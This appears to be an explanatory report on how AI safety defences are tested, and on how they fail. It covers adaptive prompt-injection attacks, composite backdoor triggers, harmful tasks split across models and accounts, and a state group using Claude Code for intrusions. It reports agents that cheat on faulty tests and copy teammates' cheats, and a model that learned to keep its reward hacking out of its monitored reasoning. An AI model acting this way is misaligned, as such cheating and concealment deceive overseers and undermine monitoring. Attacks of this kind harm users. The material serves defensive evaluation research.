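The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that make the desired reply more likely. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that work. Search methods keep the most promising attacks and use a language model to produce variations on them. The fourth method used people, who eventually beat every scenario in a prize competition. The other three methods are programs that repeatedly propose attacks, score them, keep the best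 and use the results to propose more. The researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to beat each defence.

The fixed lists overstated security partly because developers often know the lists, or similar attacks, when they design a defence. A filter can then learn what the known attacks look like without learning to recognize malicious instructions in general. The attacks on a list can also go out of date. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence tested against that attack on that model would have looked nearly perfect.

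An attack written for one model may also fail on another. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each of their three models. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the original target but only 11.8% against the other two. A list of attacks collected from one model can therefore make a different model look secure even though nobody has looked for that model's own weaknesses.

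Nasr and colleagues say that filters can still stop some unsophisticated attackers, and they did not try to measure how much extra work each defence causes, so the results don't show that these defences are worthless. But a developer can't use a near-zero score on a fixed list to claim that a defence stops people who know about it.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

One objection is that real attackers rarely have so much help. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search program had access to each filter's confidence score, and they assumed large amounts of computing power. Someone who plants instructions in a hotel review may see only whether the trick worked, and may not know which defence is in place.

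Their attack on MELON suggests that knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, but that most of the attack's success doesn't depend on it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize what its tools returned. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again, since those calls probably came from the planted text, not the user. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details.

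Ma and colleagues tested the objection more thoroughly. Their attacker sees only how often each planted instruction works, not which defence it faces or what the user has asked for. A language model uses these results to rewrite the instruction up to six times. The attacker tries each version on a set of different user requests, so it gets more than six runs, though still a small number.

Against an agent based on GPT-4o mini, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%. The objection is therefore partly right, because an outsider with a small budget achieved much less than the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues, although the two studies used different models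 and can't be compared exactly. But tests with fixed attacks still understated the risk from that outsider, at least for GPT-4o mini.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the standard one, mainly against weak defences. Ma and colleagues required it to produce something new, so it couldn't reuse a standard attack that already worked.

Newer models are also vulnerable to persistent attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all revealed every secret with only their default safety settings. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did so within ten rounds, few enough for an ordinary person to attempt.

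An attacker may not get hundreds of rounds where the operator locks out suspicious accounts. But someone attacking a widely sold assistant can buy a copy, practise on it for as long as they like and use only the finished attack on a victim. A test of that product should allow many attempts, even if the victim's copy will face only one.

### Defences that restrict actions outside the model

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly try to make a model ignore malicious text or to detect it before it does harm. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled, and uses ordinary software to check each action against rules before the agent can carry it out. If the rules for a task allow the agent to read a calendar but not to send email, a planted instruction to email someone a password should fail however persuasive it is.

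Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that researchers had tested these defences mostly on fixed attacks, as they had once tested the 12 broken ones. They proposed a harder test protocol in which the attacker knows the rules, optimizes the wording of its attacks, disguises where untrusted text came from, tries to trick users into approving bad actions, and looks for leaks that the rules don't cover. Testers would record how often a forbidden action happens, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the checks slow it down.

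The first run was much smaller than the protocol calls for. Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence, Progent, on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. They repeated the experiment three times.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
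| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. In Progent, software enforces the rules, but a language model writes and updates them. The researchers wrote one attack that presented the malicious action as a routine, authorized step, hoping this model would allow it. They didn't revise the attack after seeing the results. On Slack it did worse than the standard attack, and they suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

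The researchers did not run the adaptive attack against an undefended agent, so we can't tell whether Progent stopped it or whether it would have failed anyway. We also can't learn anything about Progent from the workspace results, because the standard attack never worked there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the result a preliminary data point. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on the same approach.

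The tests by Ma and colleagues are better evidence, since their attacker revised its attempts. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o mini, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard and 52.4% with no defence. Against DRIFT, which combines rules with a language model that looks for suspicious instructions, the success rate rose from 2.6% under the standard attack to 6.4% under the revised one. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence overall. These rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against other kinds of defence. However, six rounds of revision are a much weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues used, and none of these studies ran that stronger test on a defence of this kind.

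The protection also makes agents complete fewer of their users' tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the share completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The loss was smaller in the tests by Ma and colleagues, at most seven percentage points without an attack, but CaMeL caused the largest loss of any defence on four of the five models. Vague instructions from users are part of the problem. If someone asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the software can't determine in advance which actions to allow, and strict rules may block actions that the user wanted.

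Defences of this kind seem to be strongest when a language model plays no part in setting the rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes CoDA, a system that fixes the rules before the agent reads any untrusted text and enforces them as the model writes its output. Adaptive attacks never succeeded against it. When a language model chose the rules instead, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, though in none of the other three settings. In the study where three current models revealed all their secrets, every defence that relied on the model also broke eventually. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attacks weren't independent samples, though, so this result doesn't give a reliable upper limit on the success rate of a better attacker.

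Fixed rules come closer to a class-wide guarantee than anything else in these experiments, because the software blocks a forbidden action whatever the attacker writes. But the guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and it doesn't cover harm an attacker can do through permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to pay the bills in a folder may still pay a forged one.

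## Attacks whose parts look harmless on their own

Some attacks have no part that is harmful by itself. The attacker spreads the harm over several words, models, sessions or accounts, so a tester who examines each part separately approves them all. A careful check of each bill could find a forged one, by contrast, because a forged bill is harmful by itself.

Experiments on these attacks involve two effects. In a higher-order effect, no part does anything until the others are present, as in the XOR example. In other attacks, each part is slightly harmful or suspicious, and the attacker adds up these partial weaknesses. A large enough test of each part could detect them. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to compare results with none of the parts, each part alone, and all the parts at once.

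### Backdoors with several keys

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Many early backdoors in language models used a rare word as the trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) splits the trigger into several keys and puts them in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to. The attacker also trains the model on prompts that contain only some of the keys, paired with normal replies, so that it learns to ignore incomplete sets. With n keys there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete sets, or two for a pair of keys and 30 for five.

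With two keys, the model behaves like this:

| First key | Second key | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Normal |
| Present | Absent | Normal |
| Absent | Present | Normal |
| Present | Present | Attacker's choice |

A tester who scans for single triggers adds one candidate word at a time to clean text. This covers only the first three rows, so the scan finds nothing even if both keys are on the list. To reach the fourth row, the tester has to try pairs. A list of 50,000 words needs 50,000 single tests, but 2.5 billion tests to try every pair with one word in each of two parts of the prompt.

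This is a higher-order effect, but it is easier to find than an XOR-style leak because a tester who adds the first key to many varied texts will sometimes pick one that already contains the second. If the second key is a word that occurs in one text in a thousand, 3,000 texts give about a 95% chance of at least one activation. A scan that reuses a few short, clean texts has almost no chance of producing one.

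On an emotion-labelling task, Huang and colleagues altered 3% of the training examples for LLaMA-7B. The full set of keys then triggered the backdoor every time, while incomplete sets triggered it less than 2.06% of the time. The altered model was about one percentage point more accurate on ordinary inputs than a clean one, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Splitting the keys across parts of the prompt also makes them harder to detect with a filter that inspects each part separately. Two keys in the same part increased a language model's error in predicting the words two to six times as much as one key did.

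Some detectors check each prompt as it arrives instead of searching for the keys, because an attacker must supply all the keys at once to use the backdoor. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their detector, *LoRAScan*, and three others on 75 adapters, small add-on files that specialize a language model. The adapters contained five kinds of backdoor, including composite triggers. LoRAScan first records the adapter's internal activity on 40 ordinary prompts and selects the places where that activity is steadiest. It then rejects any prompt that causes an unusual spike there.

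LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger and accepted 96.59% of ordinary prompts. ONION, which looks for words that make the text less fluent, rejected 72.10% of the triggered prompts. The other two methods did badly on most tasks. One of them, ConfGuard, caught every trigger that made a model refuse harmless requests, but on four of the five models it caught none of the triggers that made the model express negative opinions.

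These figures pool all five kinds of backdoor, and composite triggers made up a fifth of the triggered prompts. Even if every prompt that LoRAScan missed had a composite trigger, it would have caught about 92% of the prompts with composite triggers. ONION missed more prompts than there were composite triggers, so it could have missed all of them.

LoRAScan needs access to the model's internal activity, which a customer who uses the model over the internet doesn't have. It also can't certify an adapter in advance, since it only checks prompts as they come in. Obidov and colleagues used ready-made backdoors from a public benchmark, and they acknowledge that attackers might design new ones to evade the detector.

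### Combining models that are each safe

An attacker can also combine models. A strong model may refuse harmful requests, while a weak model that rarely refuses may lack the skill to carry them out. Each would pass a misuse test on its own. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weak one.

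| Task | Strong and weak model | Best success rate of either alone | Success rate together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Scripts for hacking | Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 21.5% |

The attacker's gain might have come simply from splitting the task into easier steps. Jones and colleagues checked this by giving all the steps to one model where possible, and found that splitting the task without a second model achieved little. The table includes those attempts in the single-model results.

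For the first two pairs, this is close to a pure higher-order effect, because misuse tests of the separate models found almost nothing. This was not true of other pairs. Mixtral produced flawed code 25.3% of the time on its own, and help from Claude 3 Opus raised this only to 31.3%, so a test of Mixtral alone would have found most of the problem.

Separate tests could also have given some warning about the first pair if they had measured skill apart from willingness. In the code task, the Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the weaker models nearly always replied but wrote poor code. A tester who knew this could have guessed that the two kinds of model would complement each other. A misuse score doesn't show the difference, because both kinds score near zero.

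These models are all old now, the code and hacking tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged whether the attempts succeeded. Still, even an accurate certificate that a strong model refuses harmful requests can be weak evidence about what attackers can do with its help. What they can do also changes whenever somebody releases a new weak model, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing after deployment.

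### Tasks split over sessions and accounts

An attacker may need only one model if that model can't detect that several requests belong together. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and chat. The tasks included data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. A language model split each task into an average of six steps. Three safety filters classified the steps without access to the rest of the task, and each filter rated about 97% of the steps harmless.

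Seven agents received each task both whole and split into steps. The researchers cleared the conversation between steps, as if each request had come from a different account, but left earlier changes to the files and databases in place. The table gives the range for six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Outcome | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
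| Agent completed the task | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |

A developer who tested only whole tasks would have seen agents that almost never did harm. Agents that failed at split tasks mostly did so through ordinary errors, such as using a service incorrectly, so more capable agents might complete more of these tasks.

Splitting a task also makes it easier, and the seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gives an idea of how much. It refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%, or about one in five of those it didn't refuse. When the tasks came in steps, that share rose to about one in three. The other six agents had attempted so few of the whole tasks that the fall in refusals must explain most of the change in their results.

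Some steps looked suspicious even on their own. If a filter flags 3% of steps and a task has six steps, the filter will flag at least one step in about 17% of tasks, assuming its flags are independent. An operator who blocked every flagged step would stop some attacks without seeing the whole plan, but would presumably also block some innocent requests. Even so, the harm in most of the tasks appeared only when someone looked at the steps together.

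In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this type and a defence. One model coordinated several agents, each with its own account and a narrow piece of a difficult security exercise. The coordinator solved none of the exercises directly, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them with help from agents that didn't know the overall goal. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks that split a task within one conversation. At similar false alarm rates, it caught only about 20% of the attacks spread across accounts.

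Their defence first scores each conversation for suspiciousness and groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its conversations together. The defence caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as the researchers added ordinary traffic, and a real service has far more of it than their simulation.

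The monitor's success suggests that these attacks consist partly of weak signals that add up. If the separate conversations had revealed nothing, their suspicion scores would not have helped. But the last stage can do more than add up these signals, because a model that reads several conversations together may recognize a plan that no single conversation reveals.

This defence relies on finding conversations that belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that monitors without information about who was combining the answers stopped almost no attacks when wrongly blocked requests were kept within acceptable limits. A reference monitor with that information stopped every attack without wrongly blocking any requests.

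### Agents that see each other's work

In all these cases, somebody plans the combination. Groups of AI agents can also go wrong without an attacker, because each agent reads what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing special code to get past a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by breaking the rule to pass.

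Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the teammate's influence. Vaid didn't choose which of these agents would see a cheat, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its teammates as well. In a controlled experiment that avoids this difficulty, Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, and the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%.

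The 44% is much higher than the rate for agents working alone, apparently because of one sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Several of Vaid's experiments with the same model help separate the effect of this sentence from the effect of seeing a cheat.

| | No mention of acceptance | Agent told how acceptance works |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
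| Cheat in view | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

In the bottom right cell, the cheat also carried the label "accepted". If the sentence and the cheat worked independently, the two together would lead about 80% of agents to cheat, so they may reinforce each other somewhat. But each had a large effect by itself, so this is mainly a case of partial weaknesses adding up. The comparison is rough because the cells come from different experiments.

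A tester could have found most of this weakness without running a team of agents, because several of the experiments used planted records instead of live teammates. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record attributed the same cheat to their own earlier attempt. A single-agent test has to vary what the agent reads, including examples of rule-breaking and statements about what the system accepts.

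Without those variations, a test can rank models in the wrong order. With no accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Catching cheats didn't always prevent more cheating either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

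Tests of one agent can't show how far cheating will spread. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours, none of it labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. When those agents posted warnings, 12% were cheating after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

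### Stacked techniques

Combining techniques can also make an attack weaker. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple prompt-rewriting techniques to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. They tested the results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek Chat, and avoided newer models because those might have blocked the weaker techniques completely.

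Used alone, the techniques succeeded on average 7.0% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, 11.9% against DeepSeek Chat and 14.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. One technique succeeded far more often than the rest, at rates from 46.6% to 69.9%. A pair counted as an improvement if both rewrites were still recognizable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either technique alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs met this standard, depending on the model, and no pair met it on all three.

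The steps often interfered with each other. Some techniques changed the prompt so much that little was left for the next rewrite to use, and some second steps removed the effect of the first. Attacks could fail even when both rewrites remained recognizable. In one group of chains, both were recognizable in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time. Adding the strongest technique to a weak one often improved the results, but the pair did worse than the strongest technique alone.

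The 5% to 14% is a rough estimate. Bugnot and colleagues counted any improvement, however small, so some pairs may have succeeded by chance. They also calculated each pair's success rate only on prompts where both rewrites had survived, but used all 520 prompts for the single techniques. On the other hand, they left out about half the pairs because too few prompts survived, and some of those might have worked. An attacker who chose the order of the steps in response to failures might also do better than fixed chains.

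A tester who replaced all the single techniques with chains would usually have a weaker test. But adding chains to the single techniques could still help, because a chain that works on only 2% of prompts might succeed on some where all the single techniques fail. An attacker can try the single techniques first and then the chains, so a tester needs to know how many additional harmful goals the chains reach. The average success rates for each pair don't show this.

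### Attacks on two input channels

A web page gives an AI agent several kinds of information, including the page's code, the text visible in a screenshot and a description meant for screen readers. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built a safeguard that checks these channels separately before the agent can act. When the safeguard tests whether content comes from a trusted source, at least one check must confirm that it does, and a warning from any check blocks the action. An attacker therefore has to get past every check that examines the source.

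Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on two channels at once. They first hardened the checks against known tricks, then tried three joint attacks with 100 cases each. None succeeded. They next ran a joint attack on two channels whose checks they had not hardened, and it succeeded in all 100 paired cases.

The single-channel results had already made both outcomes almost certain. Each unhardened check had failed every time the researchers attacked it alone, so an attack on both would succeed unless its two halves interfered with each other. Each hardened check had blocked every attack on its own channel, so the pair was unlikely to fail. The 100 successes therefore came from two complete weaknesses that a tester could have found by testing one channel at a time.

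A more informative experiment would use checks that sometimes fail, because only a joint test can show how often two such checks, like two filters in a row, miss the same attacks. Pairing a hardened channel with an unhardened one would have shown whether one good check is enough to protect the agent, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this either.

Defenders can also benefit from combining channels. In full tests of the safeguard on 200 tasks, the agent took no unsafe actions. Without the safeguard's comparison between channels, 40% of the attacks that tried to make the agent believe something false got past it.

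## What a single score hides

A tester who has tried long conversations, combined techniques and tasks split between accounts usually still reports the results as one attack success rate. That rate can mislead even if the attacks were excellent. The judge may have graded the replies wrongly, or the average may hide one topic on which the system fails badly. The system may also block innocent users along with attackers, which the rate doesn't measure. Its developer may have lowered the rate without making the system safer.

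### Replacing the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and the replies fixed and changed only the judge that grades the replies. They used Garak, a popular free program that sends a model many known attacks and grades its replies. Most of Garak's own judges are simple rules, such as a search for phrases that usually mean a refusal. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, collected about 23,000 replies, and then had a language model, Grok 4.1, grade the same replies.

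The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. The rate of disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

A third model, GPT-5.2, then checked the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89%. For malware requests, it agreed with Garak's judges only 20.7% of the time. But Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing all of Garak's judges with Grok would make some results worse. One of the researchers also graded 200 replies by hand and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on 14, including ten where GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success.

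Disagreement between judges doesn't always change the success rate. If two judges disagree on 20 replies out of 100, and each calls ten of those harmful, they report the same rate. Their rates differ by 20 points only if one judge calls all 20 harmful. Erez and colleagues say that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, but they calculated this limit from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, not from an observed change in a success rate. At 97% disagreement, however, if one judge reported a rate of 10%, the other would have to report at least 87%.

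Judge errors matter most for systems that rarely fail. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a system that never fails will appear to have an attack success rate of 5%. A true rate of 4% will look like 2% if the judge misses half of the harmful replies. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them, but has to measure them separately for each kind of attack because they vary so much between attacks.

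Giving the judge more information doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of another model's actions. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only those records, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation, but a convincing justification may have made some violations look acceptable.

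### Averages over topics

Suppose a tester sends two chatbots 100 prompts on each of 50 harmful topics. Each chatbot gives 100 harmful replies to the 5,000 prompts, so both have an attack success rate of 2%.

| Harmful replies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Each of the other 49 topics | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All topics | 2% | 2% |

System B gives a harmful reply every time someone asks about nerve agents, while System A does so one time in 50. A tester could reflect this difference by giving severe topics more weight. If nerve agents counted 1,000 times as much as any other topic, System A would still score 2%, but System B would score 95%. These scores depend on the chosen weight, though, and people will disagree about what it should be. Publishing the rate of harmful replies for each severe topic avoids that disagreement.

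System A is worse than System B in some ways. If attempts on System A are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 prompts about nerve agents has about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, and the odds are the same for each of the other 49 topics. System B has a single fault, which its developer might be able to fix with one filter. System B is far more dangerous if the operator locks attackers out after a few tries, or if the attacker needs answers to many questions in a row. System A may be the bigger problem if attackers can keep trying and need only one reply.

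Results for individual topics are less precise than the average. A set of 500 prompts split evenly across 50 topics has only ten per topic, and ten prompts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The worst topic will also look bad partly by chance. Even if the true failure rate is 2% for every topic, testing each of the 50 topics with 100 prompts gives about a 54% chance that at least one will show six or more failures. Testers should therefore retest the worst topics with fresh prompts before drawing conclusions.

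### Blocking attackers and blocking users

Averaging over attacks causes a similar problem, because it understates the risk from an attacker who can choose among them. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 attacks on each of 100 harmful requests. Each attack disguises the request, for instance as computer code or as text inside an image. With the best single filter in place, the attacks worked about 17% of the time on average against one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but at least one of the 11 worked for 66% of the requests.

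The two figures can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers strengthened one defence, the average fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, while the success rate of the whole suite rose from 81% to 83%. A rise of two requests in 100 could be chance, but anyone who saw only the average would have missed it.

A filter that reads only text can't detect a request hidden in an image. The researchers therefore had the model transcribe the image and restate the hidden request in plain words, which the filter then checked. In some configurations, the filter also checked the text from before the restatement, a step called re-screening.

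These steps also expose more innocent requests to the filter. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that sound harmful but that a model should answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two of the filters they tested.

| Defence | Harmful requests for which any attack worked | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% |
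| LlamaGuard-3 alone | 66% | 29.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3, restating and re-screening | 49% | 35.5% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard, restating | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard, restating and re-screening | 43% | 83.3% |
| The same, plus rewording and voting | 30% | 84.0% |

The last row adds a second family of defences, which rewords each request several times and takes a vote among the answers. The two families miss different attacks, so they work well together. In a separate comparison without re-screening, adding the second family cut the suite's success rate from 72% to 55%, while refusals stayed at 64%. The refusal rate in the last row is 84%, but it was already 83.3% without the second family, which a reader who saw only that row would not know.

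Zhang and colleagues tested this combination with only one filter and one model. Three runs with re-screening but without the second family gave suite success rates from 35% to 56%, so the size of the last improvement is uncertain.

The 84% refusal rate applies only to deliberately borderline requests, about a quarter of which the model refused even with no defence. Similarly, the 30% covers only 11 fixed attacks, and an attacker who used a different one might do better.

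A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a developer can improve that number by making the chatbot refuse more. Adding the attack success rate and the refusal rate on borderline requests into one score wouldn't help much, because operators value them differently. A children's homework site might accept a very high refusal rate on borderline requests, while a chemistry department wouldn't. The trade-off is also uneven. When an operator was willing to refuse up to 35% of borderline requests, the suite's lowest available success rate was 66%. Raising that limit to 40% lowered the rate to 49%, but raising it further to 80% brought no more improvement.

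### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers often train a system on the same measurement they use to test it. The score can then improve because the system has learned to hide the behavior being measured. Google described an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and it sometimes took shortcuts that earned a reward without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google meant to penalize the shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too.

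Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

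The 61% measures a fall in words, though people often describe it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The 36.4% is a share of shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would then have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only 10%, from about 89 to 80.

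Google compared this with a similar training run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end of that run as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned about this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch cheating far better than one that sees only its actions and outputs. A developer who trains the model to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning may lose one of the best ways to catch it. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors.

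If the developer trained the system on the measure behind the score, the certifier needs a second measure that played no part in training. In Google's case, checking the solutions revealed what no longer appeared in the reasoning.

### The case for one number

Single scores are popular because they are useful. The security startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers results from the tracker in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and several other models in at least 10%. A buyer can compare these numbers in seconds, a regulator can set a limit, and everyone can see if the next version of a model does worse.

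A fixed score also makes it harder to choose flattering results, because a developer who can pick from 50 numbers will usually find a good one. thezvi complains that Google's report compares Gemini 4 Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always wins.

The objections apply even to a useful score like Gray Swan's, which covers 25 scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model could score 0.8% by cheating a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. Gray Swan warns that small rates add up because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. Rankings can also change with the kind of test, as Cisco's did between single prompts and conversations. A grade such as "good" contains even less information than a percentage.

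The best solution is probably to publish a few other figures with the headline score, chosen before the test so that the developer can't select them afterwards. To account for judge error, the tester can grade the same replies with at least two judges, report the attack success rate under each, and have people check a sample. To show the worst cases, the report needs the success rate for each severe topic, the number of prompts behind that rate, and the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. Refusal rates should cover borderline and ordinary requests, and must come from the same configuration as the attack results. The developer should also disclose which measures it used in training, and the tester should report at least one that the developer didn't use.

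With these figures, the two chatbots that scored 2% would no longer look the same, because System B's report would also show a 100% failure rate on nerve agents.

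## Attacks recorded on deployed systems and in public competitions

Nearly all the attacks so far came from researchers, who may combine techniques partly because the results make good papers. A criminal has no reason to use a complicated attack if a simple one works. Companies' incident reports and public hacking contests give some idea of which methods attackers choose for themselves.

### Espionage in small steps

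In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

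The operators combined two techniques. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

Two safeguards were in place. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed to stop the activity, but Anthropic's monitoring of accounts eventually detected it because it went on for so long.

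A test of one job at a time would probably have shown Claude helping, but the tester would have had little reason to call that a failure, since security firms do the same work legally. This fits the laboratory studies of split tasks. However, Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to requests for a whole attack at once, or for the separate jobs without the cover story, so we can't tell how much the splitting mattered. Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. A false claim to be a security tester fits in one prompt, so a single-prompt test that included such claims might have found much of the weakness.

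### Two leaks in Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send an employee an email that Copilot later reads. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that attackers could use such an email to steal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, in May, and Aim published it in June.

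Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes four safeguards that the attack got past:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email read like instructions to a human employee.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, but missed a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved addresses, but some approved Microsoft services would fetch outside pages on request.
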